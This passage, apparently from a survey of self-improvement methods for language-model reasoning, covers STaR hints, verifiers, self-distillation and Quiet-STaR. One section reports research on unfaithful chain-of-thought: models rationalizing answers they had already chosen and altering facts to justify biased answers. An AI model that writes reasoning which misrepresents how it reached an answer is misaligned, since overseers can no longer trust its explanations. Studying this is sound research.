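Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, use Bayes' rule to show why the second distribution should be better. Let s(r) be the probability that the model gives the right answer after writing rationale r, and let μ be the average of s(r) over the rationales it writes unaided. Then

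$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x,r)\,p(r\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=\frac{s(r)}{\mu}\,p(r\mid x).$$

Rationales that lead to the right answer more often than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. The average of s(r) rises from μ to μ + Var(s)/μ.

For example, suppose that 10% of a model's rationales are good and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while the others lead to it 10% of the time. Then μ is 0.18. Once the model conditions on the answer, the share of good rationales rises from 10% to 50%, and the average chance of success also rises to 50%.

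Sampling without a hint and keeping only the right answers would produce the same mixture. Of 100 rationales, 18 would reach the right answer, nine of them good and nine lucky. In theory, then, the hint saves computation but yields rationales no better than filtering alone would. The saving matters most on hard problems, where the model might need thousands of attempts to reach the right answer once.

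All this assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt follows Bayes' rule, which isn't guaranteed. It can write an irrelevant rationale and then copy the marked option, and the filter will accept the result. Zelikman and colleagues saw this happen when they also left some hints in the fine-tuning data. One question asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model reasoned that people wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that the answer was the train station, the marked option.

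There is also evidence that hints can produce sound reasoning. Lin and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the answers to 50 questions it had failed eight times each. For more than half of them, a GPT-5 judge found the resulting reasoning coherent and free of signs that the model had seen the answer.

Both papers treat the rationale as a hidden variable and relate hinted training to a lower bound on the model's unaided success:

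$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}\left[\log p(y\mid x,r)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left[q(r\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(r\mid x)\right].$$

Here q is the distribution of rationales that the model writes with the hint. If q stays fixed, fine-tuning on rationales from q with the hint removed raises the right-hand side. The KL term is large when the hinted rationales are unlike anything the model would write without the hint, and the bound then gives little information about how the model will perform without the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore give more weight to rationales that the unhinted model is relatively likely to write, whereas STaR weights every accepted rationale equally.

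### The experiments with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which was small for its time. The results are now of historical interest, but they show where hints help.

The first task was adding two whole numbers of up to five digits. The rationale was a scratchpad showing the sum column by column, with each carry. With worked examples alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of fine-tuning with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds STaR reached 89.5% overall. A version trained to give answers directly reached 76.3%. However, it had only 10,000 training examples, while STaR drew a new sample of 10,000 from a pool of 50,000 in each round.

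Without hints, the model made little progress on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

The other two tasks were CommonSenseQA and GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent, then the share of training problems for which the filter kept a rationale.

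| | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| *Problems used, without hints* | 69.7 | 25.0 |
| *Problems used, with hints* | 86.7 | 28.7 |

On CommonSenseQA, STaR with hints nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers alone. Zelikman and colleagues reported their best results on the same 1,221 questions they used to track progress, so the scores may be slightly high. The gain also depended on keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. When they were removed, STaR scored 60.9% without hints, hardly better than training on answers alone, and 69.9% with hints. Hints therefore added 9.0 points without the examples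 and 3.7 points with them.

On GSM8K, the run with hints scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the run without them, a difference of about eight of the 1,319 test questions. It also trained for ten more rounds, so the difference may come from the extra training.

The amount of training data the hints supplied explains much of the contrast. In the final CommonSenseQA run, the model solved 78.2% of the training problems unaided, and hints added another 8.5%, about two fifths of the problems it had failed. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.5% of the training set, or roughly 37 problems, which is under 1% of the model's failures.

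The likely reason is that the answer reveals more of the reasoning in some tasks than in others. A commonsense rationale is a sentence or two long, and a model can infer most of it from an answer such as "grocery cart". In the addition task, the digits of the sum appear one by one in the scratchpad, so the hint supplies part of the working. A GSM8K solution takes two to eight calculations, and knowing that the result is 42 does little to show which ones. A model that solves 3% of such problems can rarely work backward from the answer to a solution.

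### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, and Zelikman and colleagues describe several kinds of poor rationale that passed it. Some restated the question as if that were an argument. In one circular rationale, the model wrote that a singer whose foot caught on a wire would stumble because the answer had to be something that made the singer stumble. Other rationales made true but irrelevant statements. For example, when asked what a small dog might bark up after a squirrel ran home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer was therefore a tree.

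When GPT-J solved a GSM8K problem in far fewer steps than the reference solution, it had usually made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. In one case, however, it found a better solution. The question described three kinds of bottles and a delivery man who gave half of each kind to one house. The reference solution took seven steps to halve each kind separately, while the model halved the total of 180.

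Lucky guesses become more common as the number of possible answers falls. Suppose that 40% of a model's rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the rest end in a guess. If the answer is an arbitrary number, almost all the rationales that pass the filter are sound. With five options, 12 of every 52 accepted rationales (23%) come from guessing. With two options, 30 of every 70 do (43%). Simple word associations can raise accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 20% to about 30% without any reasoning, so the share of lucky guesses in real data may be higher than in this example.

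Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) ran into this difficulty, or a similar one, in *Generative Reward Models* when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge which of two responses was better. Fine-tuning on rationales that led to the right choice left its accuracy at 67.4%, compared with 67.8% before training. A variant that also made rationales leading to wrong choices less likely reached 73.9%, so the model had room to improve even though filtering for right answers alone had not helped.

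Zelikman and colleagues found that replacing hints with more samples at a higher temperature (0.5 or 0.7) produced worse models than STaR without hints. A model that tries ten times will solve more problems, but the more varied sampling also brought in more right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the scratchpads eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Ten samples also take about ten times as long to generate as one.

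### When the loop succeeds

The starting model must already be able to reason a little. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an earlier, smaller model than GPT-J, could not bootstrap its reasoning even on arithmetic. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out how much initial ability is needed in a simplified version of the loop without hints.

In their model, a solution has N steps, and each step has M possible results, one of which is correct. The starting model picks the correct result with probability δ + (1 − δ)/M and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones, so δ = 0 means guessing at random and δ = 1 would mean always being correct. After each round, fine-tuning reproduces exactly the step frequencies found in the accepted solutions.

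The simplest case has two steps with two possible results each. A solution reaches the right answer if both steps are right, or if both are wrong, because the errors cancel. If each step is right 60% of the time, 36% of solutions are right throughout and 16% reach the right answer through two errors. The filter keeps both kinds, so 36/52, or 69%, of the solutions it keeps have two correct steps. Fine-tuning makes that the new accuracy of each step, and the next two rounds raise it to 84% and 96%. Each round squares the odds of a correct step, which start at 1.5 to 1.

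Chang and colleagues prove that the loop also works, for any number of steps, if the model guesses at exactly one step and does better than chance at all the others. Its accuracy on the other steps makes accepted solutions contain the correct version of the guessed step more often than chance. If the model guesses at two steps, the loop makes no progress, because an error at one can always cancel an error at the other, so the final answer can't show whether either step is correct.

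Their experiments on small models roughly matched these predictions, though accuracy generally rose faster than the theory implied. With two steps at chance, the models stayed far from perfect accuracy but still improved at the remaining steps.

The theory also predicts that wrong steps fade from the training data over the rounds. This is only partly reassuring, because the theory assumes that a wrong step can reach the right answer only if another error happens to cancel it. It doesn't cover cases like the squirrel rationale, where a bad argument reliably comes with the right answer. Checking the final answer would not remove such arguments.

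Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a different starting point, a model that has learned to reason well but rarely does. The task was to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of a given bit value (its parity). A share p of the pretraining examples worked through the string bit by bit, and the others gave only the answer. The model learned to solve the problem whenever it wrote out the working, which it did only with probability p. Otherwise it guessed and was right half the time.

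One round of filtering changes the share of worked solutions to

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This doubles the odds, p/(1 − p), in each round. A model that starts with 5% worked solutions has 46% after four rounds. This is above one third, the point at which greedy decoding starts to produce the full working and the model solves the task. If guesses succeeded with probability g instead of one half, each round would multiply the odds by 1/g, so the model would improve more slowly on questions that are easy to guess.

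The proof that STaR succeeds uses a reward that checks the whole solution. In experiments where STaR rewarded only the final answer, training became unstable at high temperatures, much as Zelikman and colleagues had found. RL algorithms that can also make wrong answers less likely did not have this problem with the same reward. In both theories, the filter works by making good reasoning more frequent, so the starting model must already produce some.

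### Whether the rationales show how the model reaches its answers

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways a rationale can be unfaithful. Post-hoc reasoning justifies an answer the model has already reached, while a spurious chain has steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. Rationales written from a hint are post-hoc by design, because the model is given the answer before it writes them. The argument that went from an airport to a train station is also spurious.

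Zelikman and colleagues inspected a random sample of the hinted rationales GPT-J produced before any fine-tuning and thought they resembled "template-matching more than reasoning". One rationale was that a state's capital is in its capital city, so a courthouse is in the center of town. They also warned that STaR amplifies whatever helps with a dataset, including the dataset's social biases, and that hints could lead the model to biased answers it would not have given without them.

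Twenty crowdworkers each ranked three rationales for ten questions: one from GPT-J with worked examples only, one from GPT-J after STaR, and one by a human. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above GPT-J's original one, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one. But the human rationales came from a crowdsourced collection of poor quality, which gave "Rivers flow trough valleys" as the reason fungus grows in caves. The STaR model in this comparison had trained without hints, so the rankings don't measure the effect of rationalization. Raters also can't tell whether the model used a rationale to reach its answer, only whether the rationale is convincing.

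Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two-option questions. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to reason and used a linear probe to predict its final answer from them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.9 for nearly every model on three of the tasks. On the fourth, logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

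Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model reasoned. This changed the final answer more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did. Some models generated false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others generated correct facts followed by a conclusion that they didn't support.

Even when a model has settled on an answer early, the reasoning that follows can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced a rationale with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need the rationale to reach their answers. But when they substituted a misleading rationale on a task about spotting anachronisms, more than half of every model's answers changed.

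These were small models, but larger ones have the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports post-hoc rationalization in 15 frontier models, some of which changed the facts between two variants of a question in a way that supported a biased answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but that unfaithful rationales were more common when the belief was weak. A rationale that doesn't change the answer is therefore not necessarily unfaithful.

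The fact that a model trained with STaR writes its rationale before its answer is therefore weak evidence that the rationale affects the answer. The rationale probably contributes on problems the model cannot solve immediately, but on easy commonsense questions it may only justify an answer the model has already chosen.

Rationales written from an answer could also make poor training data, whether or not they are faithful. In use, the model must generate a rationale from the question alone, p(r|x), but its hinted examples were generated from the question and the answer, p(r|x,y). Mahan and colleagues trained their judge on rationales written with the correct choice given. It matched their best model on new examples from the training dataset, but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench, a broader test. They suspect that the hinted rationales were too unlike the model's own. Training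 on rationales from GPT-4 also gave poor accuracy at first (62.9%), but this rose to 71.7% after two more rounds in which the judge wrote its own rationales.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured the mismatch directly by comparing how certain the model was of each next token with and without the answer in view. The more the answer reduces the model's uncertainty, the more the rationale depends on information the model won't have when it is used. Telling the model not to reveal the answer made the text look slightly more independent of it but increased this dependence from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. Lin and colleagues gave their model similar instructions, so its rationales may depend on the answer even when a judge sees no sign of it.

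Training on rationales written with the answer visible lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, from 70.0% to 33.3%. The visible answers can't account for the whole drop, because the training questions contained little comparable mathematics. A smaller comparison on open-ended questions separates the two effects better. In that comparison, the way the rationale was written mattered more than whether its writer had seen the answer. Models trained on rationales written without the answer scored 45.2, and those trained on answer-visible ones scored 44.0. The score rose to 48.2 when the model writing the rationales could still see the answer but first outlined abstract steps.

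## Getting a training signal from failed attempts

STaR discards every wrong attempt. Ordinary RL uses wrong attempts, but it makes every token in them less likely. In the remainder problem from the first section, it would penalize the correct product, 192, as much as the false remainder that followed. Researchers have tried to get more training signal from failed attempts by training a verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and by showing a model what went wrong so that it can re-score its own attempt token by token.

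### V-STaR: choosing among answers

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained two models from the same samples: a generator that writes solutions and a verifier that ranks them. In each of three rounds, the generator wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, and a program checked the final answers or ran the code against tests. The generator trained on the correct solutions, as in STaR, while the verifier trained on both correct and incorrect ones.

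To train the verifier, they paired each right solution y⁺ with a wrong solution y⁻ to the same problem and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one text to another. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(V)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big)\right],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{V(y\mid x)}{G_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and G_SFT is the generator after fine-tuning on the original data. The verifier V starts as a copy of G_SFT, so r̂ is initially zero for every solution. The loss falls as V assigns more probability to correct solutions relative to incorrect ones than G_SFT did. At test time, the generator produces many candidates, and the program returns the one with the highest probability under V.

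V-STaR used Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It scored 6 to 17 percentage points above its baselines on mathematics and 4 to 12 above them on programming. One baseline, STaR with 16 samples per problem, gave a single answer, while V-STaR chose the best of 64, so part of that gap comes from the extra sampling. The other baseline also chose among 64 answers, but its verifier had trained only on samples from the first generator. On GSM8K, V-STaR also beat a majority vote over the same number of answers, so the verifier contributed to the improvement.

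The verifier chooses among answers but can't correct them. If all 64 candidates are wrong, it returns a wrong answer, so the system's accuracy can't exceed the generator's pass@64. The verifier's score also doesn't show where a solution fails or how to repair it, and, as in STaR, the generator never learns to revise. When Hosseini and colleagues used the verifier to write solutions, its accuracy began to fall after a small number of DPO updates, even as its rankings improved.

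V-STaR is now mainly of historical interest. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists it among several variants that sampled more solutions per problem and dropped STaR's hint. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes RL with automatically checked answers as the dominant way to train reasoning since DeepSeek-R1 was released in 2025. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like the eight-answer example in the first section. It needs no separate verifier, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage and provides no training signal when all the answers fail.

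### On-policy self-distillation, step by step

Distillation trains a student model to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher, usually a larger model. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or an error message. Researchers call this privileged information because the student won't have it when it is deployed.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which requires problems with reference solutions. Each training step goes as follows.

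1. The student writes one attempt from the problem alone, up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The program gives the teacher the problem, the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's attempt.
3. At each position in the attempt, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
4. The program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and averages over the attempt.
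5. The trainer changes the student's weights to reduce that distance. The teacher remains a frozen copy of the starting model.

For an attempt ŷ at problem x with reference solution y*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y^*)=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|}\mathrm{KL}\left[p_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\right],$$

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and ŷ_{<n} is the attempt up to position n.

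Suppose the student has reached "192 leaves remainder" in the remainder problem and is about to write the wrong digit. With invented probabilities, the calculation at this position is:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.18 | less likely |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | more likely |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | none |

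Each candidate token contributes p_T log(p_T/p_S) to the loss at this position, for a total of about 0.6. Robert and Qader show that the update moves each token's score in proportion to p_T − p_S, which is −0.5 for "1" and +0.5 for "3". At the earlier position where the student wrote "192", the student might have given that token a probability of 0.97 and the teacher 0.98, so the loss there is only 0.002. Training therefore concentrates on the mistake, whereas GRPO would assign the same negative advantage to the student's tokens at both positions.

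On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, Zhao and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.85 on words of style, such as "wait" and "so", but only 0.14 on mathematical tokens. To stop style from dominating, they cap the contribution of each possible token. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) give the cap as 0.05 in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*. A contribution above the cap becomes constant, so it no longer affects the update. In the example, the 0.78 for "3" would be far above the cap, so the loss would stop pushing the student towards the right digit. The cap may therefore remove some of the largest mathematical corrections along with the stylistic ones.

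OPSD also doesn't check whether the attempt was correct. *PAST* (2026) points out that the teacher's prediction at each position depends only on the attempt so far, not on how it ends. Robert and Qader cite an analysis in which distillation helped mainly on wrong attempts, and the teacher's signal on correct ones was mostly noise.

### Results against ordinary RL

Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with GRPO and SFT on three sets of competition problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with 12 samples per problem.

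| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

OPSD clearly outperformed GRPO only on the smallest model. On the two larger models, its best checkpoints beat GRPO's by less than a point, and its final checkpoints scored lower than GRPO's best. Selecting checkpoints by their test scores inflates both methods' results, and each competition has only about 30 problems. Training for more than 100 steps could also make performance collapse.

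The stronger claim is that OPSD is more efficient. It generated one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000. The efficiency gain comes from needing fewer steps. At an equal budget, Robert and Qader report that an OPSD step on Qwen3-8B took longer than a GRPO step, at 20.6 seconds versus 11.2.

It is also unclear how much the reference solution contributes. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. In OPSD, the student writes its training attempts in direct mode, but the teacher scores them in thinking mode, so the two differ even without a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with different information in the teacher's prompt and tested it in thinking mode on 384 new problems. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, and 3.1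 with a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of reference.

In another model, SmolLM3-3B, training with a full reasoning trace scored 2.0 points higher than training without a reference after 50 steps, but by step 100 every version scored below the untrained model. When the students wrote their training attempts in thinking mode, the gains became losses in both models. Much of OPSD's benefit on Qwen may therefore come from transferring skill between the two modes, and little from hindsight.

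### Learning from error messages

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes a version that uses failures more directly. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher's prompt contains feedback on the attempt, such as a runtime error, and a successful attempt at the same problem if the model has produced one. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function returning the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model re-scored its code with this feedback in its prompt, the scores changed mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range.

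SDPO can replace GRPO's advantage with one for each possible token v at each position t:

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where f is the feedback. With the probabilities in the remainder example, the advantage is −1.79 for "1" and +0.98 for "3".

On 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the samples. The tests that gave feedback during training were a random half of those used for scoring, so these figures are better for comparing the two methods with each other than with an untrained model. A variant of SDPO that averaged the advantages over each attempt still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even without token-level credit. Adding token-level credit improved accuracy further.

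SDPO also works without error messages if another attempt at the problem has succeeded. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology. If every attempt fails, this version has no success to show the teacher and, like GRPO, gets no training signal.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried putting the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt, which made the teacher more likely to repeat the failure. When the teacher wrote its own solution, its test output matched the student's 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% without the attempt. The trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. Weaker models made poor teachers, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

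### Hints inside RL

A hint can help RL on problems that a model almost never solves. GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain both. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, 94% of groups do. But the reward then favors text that works with the hint in the prompt, and the model may not be able to use the same approach without it. Deleting the hint before the update, as STaR does, means training the model on text that it might never have written without the hint.

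Self-distillation avoids this problem by leaving the hint out of the student's prompt and using it only for scoring. *VASPO* (2026) notes that both signals then evaluate the same text, so a trainer can add them. Hübotter and colleagues mixed the GRPO and SDPO advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's. The mixture beat SDPO alone on the weak Qwen3-0.6B but was slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. *MulFeRL* (2026), which adds written feedback to RL over several turns, tests its trained models in a single pass without feedback, which shows whether they retain the improvement when the feedback is removed.

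SDPO can also learn from error messages before the model's first success. Hübotter and colleagues applied it to one programming problem at a time, updating the weights after each failure. They used problems that the model solved less than 3% of the time even when given 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions with about a third of the attempts that independent sampling needed. Like Reflexion, it corrects the model during use, but it stores what the model learns in the weights rather than in text.

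### Hindsight for agents

An agent may take many actions before it learns whether it succeeded, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first gave the teacher a complete successful run of the same task by another model. After training, the agent performed worse than before. They attribute this to the teacher rewarding actions for matching that run, even when the actions made no sense given what the agent had done so far.

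Their alternative, HINT, first condenses the hindsight by having the model read the full record after each episode and write a brief diagnosis of each turn. The teacher then scores each turn's tokens using a prompt that includes that turn's diagnosis, the tool's response and the final outcome, but no later actions. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-4B on two customer-service tests and a shopping test. The agent had no training on the airline tasks.

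| Training | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| Self-distillation, full demonstration | 22.5 | 8.5 | 17.4 |
| Self-distillation, tool's response only | 30.4 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 19.6 | 68.8 |

HINT used one episode per task, while GRPO used eight, and it took about half as much computing time as GRPO on the retail tasks. Its lead over GRPO on the retail tasks was small, equal to about two of the 115 test tasks.

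In one failed episode, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, looked the name up, and got the reply "user not found". A teacher given only this reply put most of its correction on the invented name. Adding the diagnosis moved the correction to the decision to use the lookup tool. Across all turns with a wrong choice of tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the training signal on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

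The diagnoses were often poor. One of the researchers checked 75 of them and judged 32% to be wrong or useless. HINT tolerates this better than imitation does, because a bad diagnosis only shifts the teacher's probabilities. Fine-tuning on the corrected actions that the model proposed reached just 29.1% on the retail tasks. Turning the teacher's scores into one reward per turn reached 31.4%. (Methods that reward the written reflection itself come later, in "Rewarding the reflection between attempts".)

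Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, collect lessons that apply to more than one task. They ran nine models in 557 simulated tool environments with realistic errors, such as timeouts, and paired successful and failed runs of the same task. They used another model to turn the recurring mistakes into 1,170 recovery rules, which they call skills.

The training then has two stages. In the first, fine-tuning, the program returns a failed run to just before its first mistake, adds the relevant skill to the prompt, and lets the agent continue. It keeps continuations that complete the task and deletes the skill from the stored prompt, much as STaR deletes its hint. In the second stage, the agent trains with RL on its own episodes, some with injected errors. A copy of the agent with the skill in its prompt re-scores the same actions and gives more weight to those it scores higher.

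Agent-Reflex raised Qwen3-8B's average on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6, while the best competing method of similar size averaged 53.6. On two tests with unreliable tools and users, Agent-Reflex scored 45.9 and 12.3. Removing the fine-tuning on saved recoveries, which restart just before a mistake, lowered these scores by 4.6 and 3.4 points. Removing the token-level re-scoring lowered them less, by 2.2 and 2.8 points. NoisyAgent, which trains with noisy episodes and a plain success reward, scored higher on the second test, at 14.2.

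### How this differs from STaR's hint

STaR's rationalization and self-distillation both give a model information it won't have later, but they use it at different points.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| STaR with a hint | The model, with the answer in view | Makes every token of an accepted rationale more likely |
| OPSD and SDPO | The model, without help | Moves the probabilities at each position towards the teacher's |
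| HINT | The agent, without help | Does the same in turns with a usable diagnosis |
| Agent-Reflex, fine-tuning stage | The agent, with a skill in view | Makes every token of a successful continuation more likely |

In self-distillation, the student writes without seeing the hint, so its text can't contain reasoning copied from it. But the hint can still affect the probabilities the student learns to match. Suppose a customer asks an agent to "sort out" an order, and the agent should ask whether to cancel or exchange it. A teacher whose prompt includes the right outcome might give the correct action a probability of 0.9 and asking 0.1. If half of such customers want each outcome, the student minimizes the KL loss by matching the average, which is 0.45 for canceling, 0.45 for exchanging and 0.1 for asking, so it learns to guess. Robert and Qader connect this to the "imitation gap" in robotics,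 where a student copies behavior that it can't justify from its own observations.

Something similar may happen in mathematics. Robert and Qader report relative losses of up to 17% when models that reason at length were trained with privileged information. The usual explanation is that a teacher given the solution rarely uses words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns not to reconsider. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher made such words less likely both in the set-up that improved accuracy and in the one that lowered it, so this effect doesn't explain the losses by itself. Weakening the training signal at those words also barely changed how often the student wrote them.

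Self-distillation can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces. In one experiment cited by Robert and Qader, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. As with STaR, any gain is in the first attempt. Neither OPSD nor SDPO trains on text in which the model revises an answer, so a higher score doesn't show that the model has become better at correcting itself.

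Researchers disagree about what the teacher should see. Robert and Qader rank the bare final answer as the riskiest choice because the student can't reconstruct it, though they say the evidence for their ranking is incomplete. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the bare answer and the full reasoning trace gave almost the same gain. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that no kind of information was best everywhere. Robert and Qader describe one promising option, a critique that copies the student's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones. It beat a reference solution by 5.3 points. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities only at the errors, while the reference solution changed them throughout the attempt.

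## Quiet-STaR: generating a rationale at every token

STaR needs problems with known answers, and the methods in the last section need reference solutions, successful attempts or error messages. Quiet-STaR and its successors can use ordinary text, which has none of these, because they treat the next word in the text as the answer. They train a model to write a piece of reasoning, called a thought, before it predicts how the text continues, and they reward thoughts that improve the prediction.

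These methods improve the model's next prediction. The model doesn't return to an earlier answer, and it isn't prompted to in any of the experiments below. The methods still belong with self-correction because they extend STaR's way of learning, in which the model writes its own rationales and training reinforces those that led to the right text. The correction happens during training, and the signal comes from the real continuation of the passage.

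### How Quiet-STaR trains a model

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, divide each training step into three stages: think, talk and learn.

In the first stage, the model writes a thought after every token of a passage. For a passage of 256 tokens and thoughts of 16 tokens, writing the thoughts one at a time would take 4,096 passes through the model. But a single pass gives a probability distribution for the token that follows each position, so the program can sample the first token of all 256 thoughts at once. Each further pass adds one token to every thought, so the whole set takes about 16 passes.

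The difficulty is that the sampled tokens don't form a sentence together. In the paper's example, the samples after the successive tokens of "the cat sat" include "orange", "saw" and "down". Each follows sensibly only from the words before it. The program keeps the thoughts apart with an attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens the model can use at each position. A thought token can use the passage up to the point where its thought began and the earlier tokens of the same thought, but not other thoughts or the text it is supposed to help predict.

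Two new tokens mark the start and end of each thought. Zelikman and colleagues initialize both tokens' embeddings to that of a dash, which writers often use for a pause, and multiply the gradients of these embeddings by 100 so that the embeddings adapt quickly.

In the second stage, the model predicts the text with and without the thought. The first thoughts are unlike anything in the model's earlier training and make its predictions worse. A small network called the mixing head therefore compares the model's internal states in the two cases and sets a weight w for combining the predictions:

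$$\log p^{\text{talk}} = w\,\log p^{\text{base}} + (1-w)\,\log p^{\text{thought}},$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A useless thought does little damage if w is close to 1.

In the third stage, the program scores each thought by how probable it makes the next few tokens of the real text. Scoring several tokens makes the reward depend less on the exact next word. To compute these probabilities, the program feeds in the true tokens as if the model had written them. If X stands for those tokens and the model has written K thoughts at the same position, the reward for thought j is

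$$r_j=\log p^{\text{talk}}_j(X)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p^{\text{talk}}_k(X).$$

This reward replaces the advantage in the policy gradient, so thoughts that beat the average become more likely. Zelikman and colleagues ignore negative rewards because this made training more stable, though they acknowledge it may introduce bias. An ordinary next-token loss trains the predictions and the mixing head at the same time.

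Suppose the passage is a solution containing the words "192 leaves remainder 3", and the model has read as far as "remainder". To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only "3" and "1" are possible, that the program scores one token ahead, and that w is 0.5. Without a thought, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.50. It then writes two thoughts, with these invented results:

| Thought | Probability of "3" after the thought | After mixing | Log-probability | Reward |
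|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 27 = 189" | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.29 | +0.41 |
| "which is the answer" | 0.20 | 0.33 | −1.10 | −0.41 |

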